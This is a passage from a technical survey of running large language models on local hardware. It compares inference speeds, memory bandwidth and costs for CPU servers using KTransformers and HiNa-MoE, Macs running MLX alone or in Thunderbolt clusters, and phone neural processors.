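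Software falls far short of both peaks. When Chen and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3's experts through PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, AMX reached 5.4 trillion operations a second. They attribute this mainly to the order of the weights in memory. After rearranging the weights in advance to match the tiles, they reached 21.3 trillion. That agrees with measurements from an earlier project, LIA, cited in *DualPace* (Lin, Wu and Chow, 2026). LIA measured 20 trillion on Sapphire Rapids and 40 trillion on the newer Granite Rapids, up to 4.5 and 9 times the AVX-512 speeds, respectively.

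Lin and colleagues also timed two of the large matrix multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B on a 12-core Xeon and on an RTX 4090, Nvidia's previous top gaming card. The CPU was up to nearly a hundred times slower than the card with AVX-512, and about ten times slower with AMX. Twelve cores is a low count for a Xeon, so a larger one should come closer to the card's speed.

AMX helps much less with decode, because a single token fills only one of a tile's 16 rows and the processor spends most of its time waiting for weights. In the LIA measurements, Sapphire Rapids reached 4–11% of an H100's speed on work limited by arithmetic but 15–35% on work limited by memory. AMX is also largely confined to server chips (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices*). AMD's EPYC 9355 server chip doesn't have it.

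### KTransformers: attention on the GPU, experts on the CPU

KTransformers, a free program from Tsinghua University and the company Approaching.AI, splits a mixture-of-experts model between one GPU and the CPU. For DeepSeek-V3, the GPU holds the 17 billion parameters that every token uses, and ordinary memory holds the 654 billion in routed experts. At 16 bits per parameter, the GPU's share is 34 GB, which fits on a 40 GB Nvidia A100, a data-center card from 2020. At 4 bits, it is under 9 GB and fits on a 16 GB RTX 4080 gaming card.

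In each layer, the GPU computes attention and selects the eight experts. It then sends the token's activations to the CPU, which runs those experts while the GPU runs the shared one. The program adds the two results and moves on to the next layer. Only 7,168 numbers per token cross between the processors in each direction at each layer. If the program instead sent the weights of the chosen experts to the GPU, it would move 41 GB per token at 16 bits. The PCIe 4.0 link in the test machine carries at most 32 GB/s, so even at full speed the transfer would take about 1.3 seconds per token.

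Much of the engineering is meant to keep the processors from waiting for each other. The test server had two Xeons, and each could read its own memory at 220 GB/s but the other's at only 125 GB/s. KTransformers therefore splits every expert in two, and each Xeon processes the half stored in its own memory, which made decode up to 63% faster. It uses the CPU's AMX instructions when an expert has more than four tokens to process and AVX-512 otherwise.

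Even then, the CPU was busy only 74% of the time during decode and the GPU 28%, because each layer has to finish before the next can start. Expert Deferral, the program's most unusual feature, relaxes that requirement. The CPU finishes the five experts with the highest routing scores first and adds the results of the other three one layer late, while the GPU is computing the next attention step. This made decode 33% faster. Deferral also changes the model's calculations, so Chen and colleagues tested the accuracy of the 4-bit version, which defers six of the eight experts. Its average score on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks, fell by 0.5%, compared with 13.3% when they skipped the six experts. Wang and colleagues still count the altered calculation as a loss of quality.

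The tests covered DeepSeek-V3, the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2.5 and a 57-billion-parameter Qwen model. At 16 bits, with the A100, DeepSeek-V3 decoded 5.9 tokens a second without deferral, and a 33% gain from deferral would bring that to 7.8. At 4 bits, Wang and colleagues report that KTransformers on its original hardware decodes about 16 tokens a second and prefills a little over 500 a second with a 2,048-token prompt. An 8,000-token prompt takes about 20 seconds to process.

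For a single user, more GPUs add little speed. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes a test of 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 on a server with eight Nvidia L20 cards. Going from one card to eight raised the speed by 26% for a single request, compared with 264% for eight requests at once.

KTransformers supported Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 on the day each came out and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by May 2026, according to its release notes. Since March 2026 it has also run on CPUs that have only the older AVX2 instructions, including those in most desktop PCs.

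### Long prompts: sending the experts to the GPU after all

Most local machines don't match the speed of cloud services. Wang and colleagues take that speed to mean a first word within 30 seconds, even for long prompts, and at least 20 tokens a second after that. They aimed to reach both targets using unmodified weights on the EPYC server with one or two RTX 5090 cards.

For prefill, the program runs everything on the GPU instead of dividing the work as KTransformers does. The tokens in a long prompt use nearly every expert, so nearly all of them must be copied to the GPU, but each weight crosses the PCIe link only once per prompt instead of once per token. While the GPU works on one set of experts, the program copies the next into a buffer on the card. One layer's routed experts take up 11.3 GB, which fits easily in the card's 32 GB of memory.

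With one RTX 5090, this method processes a 32,000-token prompt within 30 seconds, at up to 1,200 tokens a second. With two cards, it processes 45,000 tokens in that time. It doesn't suit short prompts, because the server's PCIe 5.0 link carries about 64 GB/s, so moving 654 GB takes at least ten seconds regardless of prompt length. The system therefore processes prompts of up to 4,000 tokens on the CPU.

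Decode follows the KTransformers pattern of running the experts on the CPU. CPUs have no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the team wrote a routine that expands the weights to 16 bits inside the registers, much as llama.cpp unpacks its 4-bit formats. The routine reads weights at up to 947 GB/s, 77% of the server's theoretical bandwidth. The full 8-bit DeepSeek-R1 generates 21.5 tokens a second, and about 20 with 32,000 tokens of context. The trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 generates 22.4.

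A 4-bit DeepSeek-R1 reaches 28 tokens a second on this server. With the same model, KTransformers reaches 22 and ik_llama.cpp, a variant of llama.cpp, reaches 14, so the choice of software alone can double the speed.

Serving several users at once increases total output less than it would on a GPU. Six simultaneous requests raised it by only 61%, because each request uses its own experts and the CPU has to read most of them separately.

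### HiNa-MoE

Standard GPU software can't read KTransformers' rearranged weights, so a program that moves an expert to the GPU must convert its weights back or keep a second copy of them. *HiNa-MoE* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), from China's National University of Defense Technology, leaves the weights in their normal order and rearranges the activations instead. The activations are far smaller, and the software has to copy them anyway when it gathers the tokens for each expert.

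HiNa-MoE also simplifies the problem of near and far memory. It has the operating system spread the weights evenly, in small pages, across the memory of all the processors, then finds which pieces of each matrix are near each processor. Each processor multiplies the pieces near it, and the program adds up the partial results. Adding all this to IPEX, Intel's extension for PyTorch, required changing about 30 lines of code.

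The team's main machine had two Xeon Gold 6430 processors, each reading its own memory at 234 GB/s. On single layers with the dimensions of real models, including DeepSeek-V3, HiNa-MoE was on average 1.68 times as fast as KTransformers. It used up to 96% of the measured bandwidth, so better software could speed up this part of decode only slightly.

The complete models tested were smaller. Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B ran entirely on the CPUs, up to 2.09 times as fast as with plain IPEX. At 16 bits, the server's memory bandwidth would cap them at about 18 and 75 tokens a second, respectively. Both would fit in a well-equipped desktop PC. HiNa-MoE speeds up the part of a very large model that runs on the CPU, but Yang and colleagues did not run a complete model of DeepSeek's size without a GPU.

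They also tried a pair of Xeon Max processors, which have built-in high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in data-center GPUs. Together the two processors read this memory at 853 GB/s, nearly twice as fast as the main machine, but they had only 128 GB of it, too little to hold the complete models in the tests.

### What the GPU contributes

Most of the results for very large models depend on a discrete GPU, if only a modest one.

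| System and model | CPUs | Discrete GPU | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTransformers, DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits | 2 Xeon 8452Y | RTX 4080 | about 500 | 16 |
| KTransformers, DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits | 2 Xeon 8452Y | A100 | – | 5.9, or about 7.8 with deferral |
| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits | 2 EPYC 9355 | RTX 5090 | up to 1,200 | 21.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, Kimi-K2 at 8 bits | 2 EPYC 9355 | RTX 5090 | – | 22.4 |
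| HiNa-MoE, Qwen2-57B-A14B | 2 Xeon 6430 | RTX A6000 | 1,190–1,360, or up to 2,130 with some experts on the GPU | up to 1.25 times KTransformers |
| HiNa-MoE, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 Xeon 6430 | none | – | up to 2.09 times IPEX |

None of these teams measured DeepSeek without a GPU, but their figures allow an estimate. On the EPYC server, the CPUs spend about 450 microseconds per layer on the experts, which means they read about 780 GB/s. At that rate, they would need another 22 milliseconds per token to read the 17 GB that the GPU normally handles. The GPU takes about 21 milliseconds, so with a short text the CPUs alone could in principle decode at about the same speed, 21 tokens a second.

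That is a best case, because it assumes equally good software for the attention layers. Many programs run much slower than that on machines with two processors, as happened on the 96-core server in the previous section. Long texts would widen the gap, because attention needs much more arithmetic for them. On a server CPU alone, gpt-oss-120b lost more than three-quarters of its speed by 16,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 with attention on an RTX 5090 is barely slower at 32,000.

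Prefill slows more without the GPU, by an amount that depends on what the GPU was doing. In the KTransformers design, the CPU's share already takes most of the time. Yang and colleagues timed Qwen2-57B-A14B in this arrangement with a 2,000-token prompt and found that each layer took 1.5 milliseconds for attention on the GPU and 67 for the routed experts on the CPU. With 32,000 tokens, the times were 85 and 920 milliseconds. If the CPU ran attention at the speed it achieves on the experts, moving attention to the CPU would lengthen prefill by about 14% for the short prompt and 50% for the long one. The CPU would also have to run the shared experts. In total, the active parameters it handles per token would rise from about 6 billion to 14 billion for the Qwen model and from 20.4 billion to 37.4 billion for DeepSeek-V3. KTransformers' prefill speed of 500 tokens a second with DeepSeek-V3 might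 therefore drop to about 270.

The loss is much larger against a machine that streams the experts to its GPU. On the EPYC server, Wang and colleagues found that prefill was more than ten times slower on the CPU than with this streaming for prompts of 20,000 to 32,000 tokens. A document that takes 30 seconds with one gaming card would take over five minutes without it. Xeons with AMX would do better. Wang and colleagues estimate that KTransformers would take about 100 seconds to process a 32,000-token prompt, though that setup still uses a GPU for attention.

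A server without a GPU could therefore run a very large model for normal conversation, but it would run coding agents as poorly as a desktop CPU does.

### What such a server costs

Wang and colleagues put DDR5 memory at about $3 per GB and the high-bandwidth memory on data-center GPUs at about $30. At those prices, the 1,152 GB in their server costs about $3,500, and the same amount of high-bandwidth memory would cost about $35,000. They give no source or date for the DDR5 price. Memory prices swing widely, and at $10 per GB the server's memory would cost about $11,500.

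The RTX 5090 could cost more than the memory. Nvidia's list price is $1,999, and the Newegg prices mentioned earlier were at least three times that, or about $6,000. None of the three teams gives a price for a whole machine. Including two server processors, a board and a power supply, a reasonable guess for the total is $15,000 to $30,000 with the card and $6,000 less without it.

Holding the same model entirely in GPU memory costs far more. Son and colleagues price five 80 GB H100s at up to $200,000. The 8-bit DeepSeek-R1 would need at least nine, which would cost about $360,000 at that price, not counting the servers. Those GPUs could serve many more people at once, so the CPU server is better value mainly for a person or small team with few requests.

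A cheaper server could use 512 GB of memory, since the 4-bit DeepSeek-R1 needs 404 GB. That memory would cost about $1,500 at the same $3 per GB. The server could also use one EPYC processor instead of two, but this would halve the bandwidth. Wang and colleagues expect decode speed to fall roughly in proportion, which would mean about 14 tokens a second instead of 28, with a GPU still handling attention.

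## Macs: one machine and several linked together

A CPU server can hold the largest models in memory, but it processes long prompts slowly without a discrete GPU. A Mac's GPU can use nearly all the machine's memory and does arithmetic much faster than a CPU, so a single Mac can hold a large model and process prompts at a useful speed. Four Macs linked by Thunderbolt cables can run models too large for any one of them.

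### MLX

Mac users have two main choices of software, llama.cpp and MLX. Apple's machine-learning researchers released MLX as open source in 2023. It is a library for calculating with arrays, which are blocks of numbers such as a weight matrix. A companion package, MLX LM, uses it to run language models.

An MLX array stays in unified memory, so a program can switch between the CPU and the GPU without the copying that a PC with a discrete GPU would require.

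MLX also delays its calculations. When a program calls MLX to multiply two arrays, MLX only records the operation, then does the arithmetic once the program needs a result, such as the next token. By then it has a long list of operations that it can send to the GPU in a few large batches. On an M4 Pro, Yemets and colleagues found that the CPU took 0.54 milliseconds to prepare one token's operations, but MLX LM did this while the GPU was still busy with the previous token, so almost none of that time added to the 6 milliseconds each token took.

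MLX has built-in quantization. Apple says one command converts a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to 4 bits in a few seconds. The usual MLX format also stores a scale and an offset for each group of 64 weights, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight, the same as llama.cpp's Q4_K.

### Neural Accelerators and the Neural Engine

Apple's Neural Engine and Neural Accelerators are different pieces of hardware. The Neural Engine is a neural processor, a separate unit on the chip. The Neural Accelerators, new with the M5 generation, are matrix units inside the GPU. Apple's *Accelerate your machine learning workloads with the M5 and A19 GPUs* explains that every GPU core has one next to its ordinary arithmetic units, so a chip with more GPU cores also has more Neural Accelerators.

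Papers disagree about whether MLX uses the Neural Engine or only the GPU. Rajesh, Jodhpurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Production-Grade Local LLM Inference on Apple Silicon*, credit MLX with the best speed on "Apple GPUs/Neural Engine". AtomGradient (2026), in *Disaggregated LLM Inference on Apple Silicon*, treats MLX as GPU-only. To run prefill on the Neural Engine, AtomGradient had to use Core ML, a different Apple framework, and write a converter to pass the KV cache back to MLX.

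Apple's documentation supports AtomGradient's account. The README of Apple's *MLX* lists the CPU and the GPU as the supported devices on Mac. In Apple's *Running ML Models on software and hardware stack layer*, a company engineer says that apps reach the Neural Engine through Core ML and that there is no public language for programming it directly. MLX does use the Neural Accelerators, from macOS 26.2 onward, because they are part of the GPU.

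The neural accelerators in the M5's GPU make a large difference to prefill and very little to decode, as the roofline model predicts. Apple compared M5 and M4 MacBook Pros, each with 24 GB of memory, on six models with a 4,096-token prompt. The M5 produced the first token 3.3 to 4.1 times sooner. It generated later tokens 19–27% faster, roughly in line with its 28% higher memory bandwidth (153 GB/s against 120).

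The M5 took less than 10 seconds to process the prompt with a dense 14B model at 4 bits. That implies at least 11 trillion operations a second, about 14 times the rate of the 16-core Ryzen desktop running llama.cpp. A laptop without a discrete GPU can therefore avoid most of the prompt-processing wait that makes CPUs unsuitable for coding agents.

### MLX or llama.cpp

In early tests, MLX was clearly faster than llama.cpp. On an M2 Ultra, Rajesh and colleagues measured about 230 tokens a second with MLX and 150 with llama.cpp, using small Qwen2.5 models. With 32,000 tokens of context, llama.cpp slowed to about 1.2 tokens a second.

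The gap has since narrowed. Rathnayaka, Waschkowski and Wesemann (2026), in *BaseRT*, tested versions from around June 2026 on an M4 Pro. They sell neither program but are promoting a competitor to both. These are their results at 4 bits, in tokens per second:

| Model | Decode, llama.cpp | Decode, MLX | 2,048-token prefill, llama.cpp | 2,048-token prefill, MLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 102 | 112 | 864 | 934 |
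| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 58 | 69 | 558 | 644 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81 | 83 | 601 | 720 |

BaseRT decoded 84 tokens a second with the Qwen model. The model has about 3 billion active parameters at 4.5 bits each, so the M4 Pro's memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s would allow about 160 tokens a second. All three programs reach roughly half of that.

The ranking also depends on the chip. Yemets and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from Liquid AI on two Macs. On an M2 Pro, llama.cpp read prompts about twice as fast as MLX and decoded 8% faster. On an M3 Ultra, it read prompts 12% faster than MLX did with its own formats, but decoded 6% slower. Today, the difference is usually too small to affect which models are practical.

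### Which GPU techniques still work on a Mac

Researchers have published many ways to speed up inference, but they develop and test most of them on Nvidia server GPUs that handle many requests at once. Yemets and colleagues at MacPaw, a software company in Kyiv, tested which of these methods help one person using a Mac. Their main tests ran one request at a time on four Apple chips (M2, M2 Pro, M4 Pro and M3 Ultra). They repeated tests on an RTX 4090 where they could match the setup.

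#### Pruning the KV cache

Pruning shrinks the KV cache after prefill. The software scores each stored token by its predicted importance to later tokens and discards the lowest-scoring ones. Decode then compares each new token with fewer earlier ones, but scoring and rearranging the cache take time.

The largest gains came from ExpectedAttention, which Yemets and colleagues set to remove 75% of the cache. With Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, a 4,096-token prompt and a 256-token answer, it made the whole request 1.75 times as fast on the M2 Pro, 1.72 times on the M4 Pro and 1.61 times on the M3 Ultra. On the RTX 4090, the request ran slightly slower, at 0.98 times the unpruned speed. Four simpler methods that removed half the cache reached 1.36–1.50 times the unpruned speed on the Macs and 0.99–1.02 times on the RTX 4090. A sixth method, FastKVzip, was slower than no pruning on every machine. With a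 512-token prompt, no method exceeded 1.24 times the unpruned speed.

Memory bandwidth cannot explain gains this large. At 4,096 tokens the cache is only about 0.6 GB, against 8 GB of weights, so removing three-quarters of it cuts the data read per token by about 5%. The attention calculations must have been slow on the Macs. The team ran these tests in Transformers, a general-purpose library, rather than MLX or llama.cpp. Pruning would probably help less in software with faster attention for Apple's GPUs, just as it helped less on the RTX 4090.

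Pruning also discards information, and the study did not check whether the answers got worse. Pruning saves memory only with longer prompts. On the M4 Pro, peak memory use fell by 20–26% at 4,096 tokens but rose by as much as 156% at 512, because the scoring itself needs temporary memory.

#### Speculative decoding

The six versions of speculative decoding in the main comparison differ mostly in how they guess the tokens that the main model then checks. The table shows how much each version changes the overall speed of Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, including the time to read the prompt.

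| Method | Source of the guesses | Guesses accepted per round | M2 Pro | M3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | a smaller language model | 2.4–2.5 | −21.5% | −22.0% |
| N-gram | stored continuations of matching text | 0.6–0.7 | −5.5% | −3.3% |
| Cascade | a small model helped by N-gram | 1.5–1.6 | −19.5% | −18.5% |
| EAGLE-3 | an add-on that reads the main model's internal state | 0.4–0.5 | −14.4% | −13.0% |
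| DFlash | an add-on that guesses a whole block at once | 2.6–2.7 | −32.5% | −33.6% |
| DDTree | DFlash's guesses arranged as a tree of alternatives | 3.5–3.6 | −28.0% | −32.8% |

Accepting more guesses did not help if each round cost too much. The paper's formula for decode, slightly simplified, is:

speedup ≈ tokens gained per round × normal time per token ÷ (drafting + checking + bookkeeping)

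On the M3 Ultra, for example, the model generated 156.7 tokens a second without DFlash, or one every 6.4 milliseconds. DFlash lowered the speed to 60 tokens a second, even though each round yielded an average of 3.57 tokens (2.57 accepted guesses and one that the main model produced itself). Each round therefore took about 60 milliseconds, in which the Mac could have generated nine tokens without DFlash.

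Checking several guesses should take little more time than checking one, because a single reading of the weights can serve them all. On the RTX 4090, multiplying a 4-bit matrix by eight tokens took only 5–12% longer than multiplying it by one, but in MLX it took about five times as long. Yemets and colleagues wrote a better routine that reduced this to 4.1–4.5 times. They attribute the slowdown to MLX's software and do not claim that the hardware is responsible.

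Even when checking drafted tokens takes little time, using a drafting model can slow generation. With a 4-bit 8B model and a small drafting model, the RTX 4090 also slowed, from 151 tokens a second to between 86 and 117. A small quantized model already generates each token so quickly that drafting can save little time, and the drafting model still has to run one token at a time.

The workload also reduced the gain from speculative decoding. The prompts were long and the answers short, so much of the total time went to prefill, which speculative decoding cannot shorten. In one run on an M3 Pro, prefill took 2.60 seconds and decode 3.39, so even instant decode would have made that request only 2.3 times as fast. Chat is also harder to predict than mathematics. DFlash's developers report that each round yields 7.8 tokens on a set of math problems but only 4.4 in conversation.

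A few side experiments did show gains. On the M3 Pro, DDTree sped up a 16-bit Qwen3-4B by 15.5% overall and by 40% in decode alone. In a test of the improved checking routine, an 8B model reached 79.9 tokens a second with two guesses per round, compared with 52.4 without guessing. That result comes from two 256-token runs and excludes prefill. Longer answers and slower models might make speculative decoding worthwhile on a Mac, but the two- to sixfold gains reported for server GPUs may not carry over.

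#### GPU routines

A GPU routine, or kernel, is the small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying by a weight matrix. The team rewrote three Nvidia designs for Apple's GPUs:

- Marlin multiplies by 4-bit weights. It gave no benefit in normal decode, because MLX already read the weights at about 80% of peak bandwidth, but it helped by 9–20% when two to eight tokens went through together.
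- FlashInfer divides the KV cache into pieces that different parts of the GPU process at the same time. With 16,000 tokens of context it made Qwen3-4B 20% faster on the M4 Pro and 3% slower on the M2. Dividing the work has a fixed cost, which pays off only if the GPU would otherwise have idle capacity.
- A simplified routine for mixture-of-experts models helped on all four chips, by 3–12%. It leaves out the sorting and scheduling that Nvidia's versions need for large batches, since a single user has only one token to process at a time.

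Yemets and colleagues also found that Apple's public programming tools lack an equivalent of an Nvidia instruction that fetches the next data while the GPU works on the current data. Apple's own software uses such an instruction, but outside developers have no documented way to use it.

#### Quantization, and the gap to an RTX 4090

The quantization tests used the same Liquid AI model, which has about 1 billion active parameters. All the figures below come from llama.cpp, with a 1,024-token prompt and a 512-token answer.

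| | M2 Pro | M3 Ultra | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill at 8 bits (tokens/s) | 1,120 | 3,680 | 13,308 |
| Decode at 4 bits (tokens/s) | 129 | 232 | 469 |
| Decode gain from 8 bits to 4 | 64% | 20% | 38% |

The M2 Pro has the least bandwidth and gains the most from smaller weights. It could not hold the 16-bit version. The M3 Ultra gains little because fixed overhead per token takes up more of its time. It has 81% of the RTX 4090's bandwidth but decodes this model at half the speed. Yemets and colleagues suspect that the slowdown comes from the part of llama.cpp that schedules work on Apple GPUs.

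Most people download models in Q4_K_M, one of llama.cpp's K formats. On the Macs, llama.cpp processed prompts up to 17% more slowly with K formats than with Q8_0. On the RTX 4090, the paper directly compares only one K format, Q5_K_M, which showed no such slowdown. The older Q4_0 was faster than Q4_K_M on both Macs, in prefill and in decode, with no clear difference in accuracy on the two benchmarks.

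For a small model that fits on both, a top Mac from the previous generation was thus about half as fast as a strong gaming card in decode and between a quarter and a third as fast in prefill. Apple aimed to narrow the prefill gap with the M5.

### One Mac Studio: M5 Ultra against M3 Ultra

Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (October 15, 2026) compares the M5 Ultra with the M3 Ultra, each in a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. The single-machine tests ran two dense models, Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits and Mistral Medium 3.5 with 128 billion at 8 bits, on prompts of 8,192 or 65,536 tokens. With the longer prompts, which are realistic for coding agents, the models took up 68 GB and 158 GB of memory, respectively.

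The M5 Ultra produced the first token up to 4.6 times sooner. If the same factor applied to MacPaw's test, the M5 Ultra would process prompts at about 17,000 tokens a second, somewhat faster than the RTX 4090. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different models and software, but slow prefill no longer looks like a serious weakness of the best Macs.

Decode was 1.6 times as fast. Apple attributes this to memory bandwidth, but bandwidth rose only 1.47 times, from 819 GB/s to 1.2 TB/s. Rounding could explain part of the difference, since the true figure could be as high as 1.25 TB/s, which would make the ratio 1.53. The M5 generation's larger GPU caches may explain some of the rest. A newer chip can also reduce the time spent on things other than reading weights, which the MacPaw results suggest was much of the M3 Ultra's total.

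Dense models of this size are still slow. The M5 Ultra can decode the 8-bit Mistral at no more than about 9 tokens a second, before counting the KV cache, so the machine's large memory is most useful for mixture-of-experts models.

### Splitting a model between Macs

Meta released such a model on the same day as Apple's test. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that it has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a maximum text length of a million tokens. Meta built it for coding and agents and promotes it specifically for Mac Studios with the M5 Ultra.

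At 16 bits, the weights would need more than 1.6 TB. Apple used a 4-bit format called NVFP4, which reduces them to about 493 GB. A 512 GB Mac would have 19 GB left, too little for the KV cache, intermediate results and the operating system, so the model needs at least two machines. MLX can divide it between them in two ways.

Pipeline splitting divides the model's layers between machines. With two Macs, one stores the first half and the other stores the second half. The first Mac runs a token through its layers and sends the resulting activations to the second, which finishes the calculation. The machines exchange little data, but one user's text doesn't come out any faster, because each Mac waits while the other works.

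Tensor splitting divides every layer by width. With four Macs, each stores about a quarter of each large weight matrix, and all four work on the same token. Each reads only a quarter of the weights, so decode could in principle be four times as fast. The drawback is that the Macs have to exchange and combine their partial results in every layer, for every token.

These messages are small, so the delay before each one arrives matters more than the cable's capacity. Since macOS 26.2, Macs with Thunderbolt 5 have supported remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data straight from one machine's memory to another's, bypassing most of the operating system. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that RDMA raised the speed of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on four M3 Ultras from 5 tokens a second to 25.

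Setting up a cluster takes some patience but little expertise. Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* recommends connecting every Mac directly to every other, which takes six cables for four machines. The user turns on RDMA in each Mac's settings, runs one command to detect the connections, and runs another to start the model. When Geerling wrote *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, he knew of no Thunderbolt 5 switch that could replace the direct cables, and he could connect at most four Macs. He warns that managing clusters can be painful.

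### Muse Spark Open on four Macs

With tensor splitting across four M5 Ultras and 8,192 tokens of context, Muse Spark Open generated just over 36 tokens a second in Apple's test. The decode ceiling shows how much of the hardware's potential that is. If all the weights take up the same space on average, the 42 billion active parameters occupy:

493 GB × 42 ÷ 816 ≈ 25 GB per token

| Arrangement | Bandwidth in use at one time | Decode ceiling |
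|---|---|---|
| Two Macs, pipeline | 1,200 GB/s | 47 tokens/s |
| Two Macs, tensor | 2,400 GB/s | 95 tokens/s |
| Four Macs, tensor | 4,800 GB/s | 189 tokens/s |

By this calculation, the four Macs reached about a fifth of their ceiling. The true ceiling may be lower, because Apple's 493 GB version of the model probably stores some weights at higher precision. At 4.5 bits per weight, it would take up 459 GB. If the extra 34 GB all belonged to weights that are read for every token, each token would require reading 58 GB, and the ceiling for four Macs would be 83 tokens a second, still more than twice the speed they reached.

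Each token took nearly 28 milliseconds, but reading the weights at full bandwidth accounts for only 5 to 12 of those. Most of the rest probably went to exchanging results and to the many small operations in each layer. The time these take doesn't fall in proportion to the number of machines.

Tests on older Macs fit this explanation. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives Geerling's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 32 billion active parameters. Two Macs generated 21.6 tokens a second and four generated 28.3, only 31% more. Dense models benefit more. In Apple's demonstration with a 27B Qwen model, four M3 Ultras were nearly three times as fast as one. Each Mac needed about 16 milliseconds per token to read its weights, so the time spent on exchanges mattered less. MacRumors' *New Mac Studio Can Be Clustered Together for Faster AI Performance* (2026) reports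 a similar claim from Apple that four of the new machines are three times as fast as one.

For very large mixture-of-experts models, the main reason to add Macs is memory. Four machines with 512 GB each have 2,048 GB in total, enough even for Kimi K3 at 4.5 bits per weight. Linking them also shortens the wait for long prompts, by a factor of up to 1.8 according to *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (Voorhees, 2026).

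A cluster can also fine-tune models, which means training them further on new examples. In the same Apple demonstration, four M3 Ultras fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model at about 600 tokens a second, or more than 50 million a day, compared with 180 a second on one machine.

### Price, power and daily use

According to Voorhees, an M5 Ultra Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory and 2 TB of storage costs over $11,000. As of mid-October, Apple planned to release the 512 GB version at the end of the year but had not announced its price. Two of the 256 GB machines would not have enough memory for Muse Spark Open, but four would, at a total cost of more than $44,000.

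A server like those in the previous section would be cheaper, at roughly $15,000 to $30,000 including a gaming card. With the card handling attention, it decodes 28 tokens a second on the 4-bit DeepSeek-R1, which has slightly fewer active parameters than Muse Spark Open. The four Macs are somewhat faster, need no discrete GPU and come ready to use.

Macs also use little electricity. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts for the M5 Ultra machine and 200 for the M3 Ultra. Four M5 Ultras would draw up to about 1,200 watts, less than many electric heaters, so the cluster can run in an ordinary home or office.

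*M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review* (Viticci, 2026) describes several days with a single 256 GB machine. Viticci writes about Apple products for a living and calls himself a tinkerer, not an AI developer. The recent model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ran well enough that he made it the default for the personal assistants he uses most. It stayed fast in long sessions, where assistants go through many rounds of reading and writing. He found that his PC with an RTX 5090 still has an advantage because of its higher memory bandwidth, but he prefers the Mac because it is smaller, cooler and quieter.

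He writes that by the time the Mac had paid for itself, a buyer could have had several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription, with better performance. He runs models locally for privacy, control of costs and curiosity. For coding, he sometimes uses the local model alone and sometimes has OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which runs in the cloud, delegate tasks to it.

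## Phones and their neural processors

A phone has the same basic layout as a Mac, and the high-end phones that researchers test have 12 to 24 GB of unified memory. On a Mac, the integrated GPU does nearly all the work of running a language model. On a phone, the neural processor (NPU) is by far the fastest at arithmetic, but it is harder to program, and the CPU is usually faster at decode.

### Qualcomm's Hexagon

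Most published work on phones uses Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, whose NPU, the Hexagon, has the broadest software support. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hexagon's vector and matrix units. The four to six vector units process 1,024 bits at a time and handle general work, such as unpacking weights. The matrix unit multiplies tiles of 32 × 32 numbers, much like Intel's AMX. On a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, it reached 12 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, more than 300 times the speed of a single vector thread.

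The matrix unit can read only from 8 MB of local memory inside the NPU. Even a 1-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per weight is about 70 times that size, so its weights have to be loaded in small pieces. A CPU's cache loads data automatically, but on the Hexagon the program must schedule every transfer.

Qualcomm's standard way to use the Hexagon is a closed library called QNN. Developers first convert a model into a static graph, a fixed list of operations on blocks of numbers whose sizes can't change later. Qualcomm had not disclosed the matrix unit's instructions, so Hao and colleagues worked out the 16-bit ones from the company's compiled libraries. Older Hexagons can also address only a limited amount of memory. The limit is 2 GB on the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2, so Hao and colleagues' system can't run models with 3 billion or more parameters on that chip, however much memory the phone has.

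### Apple's Neural Engine

iPhones have a Neural Engine, as Macs do, and apps reach it through Core ML there too, so outsiders can't easily write their own routines for it. Cai and colleagues expect the NPU's advantage in prefill to carry over to Apple's chips, but they tested only Qualcomm's.

*Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the Neural Engine in the iPhone's A18 chip at 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the Hexagon processor in the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 at 73 trillion. Such ratings are a poor guide to real speed. Cai and colleagues measured only 16 trillion on the 8 Gen 3's successor, the Snapdragon 8 Elite.

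### Which models fit

The open-weight models that researchers run on phones in 2026 have roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read images as well as text, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B and Google's Gemma4-E2B. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that operates other apps by reading the screen and choosing the next tap.

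At 4.5 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4.5 GB and a 14-billion-parameter one about 8 GB. A 16 GB phone could hold the larger model alongside the operating system and a few apps, but its memory delivers at most 60 GB/s to the CPU, which would limit decoding to under 8 tokens a second. Yang and colleagues' argument that memory capacity may no longer be the barrier on recent devices, and that speed and heat are the real problems, seems right for dense models.

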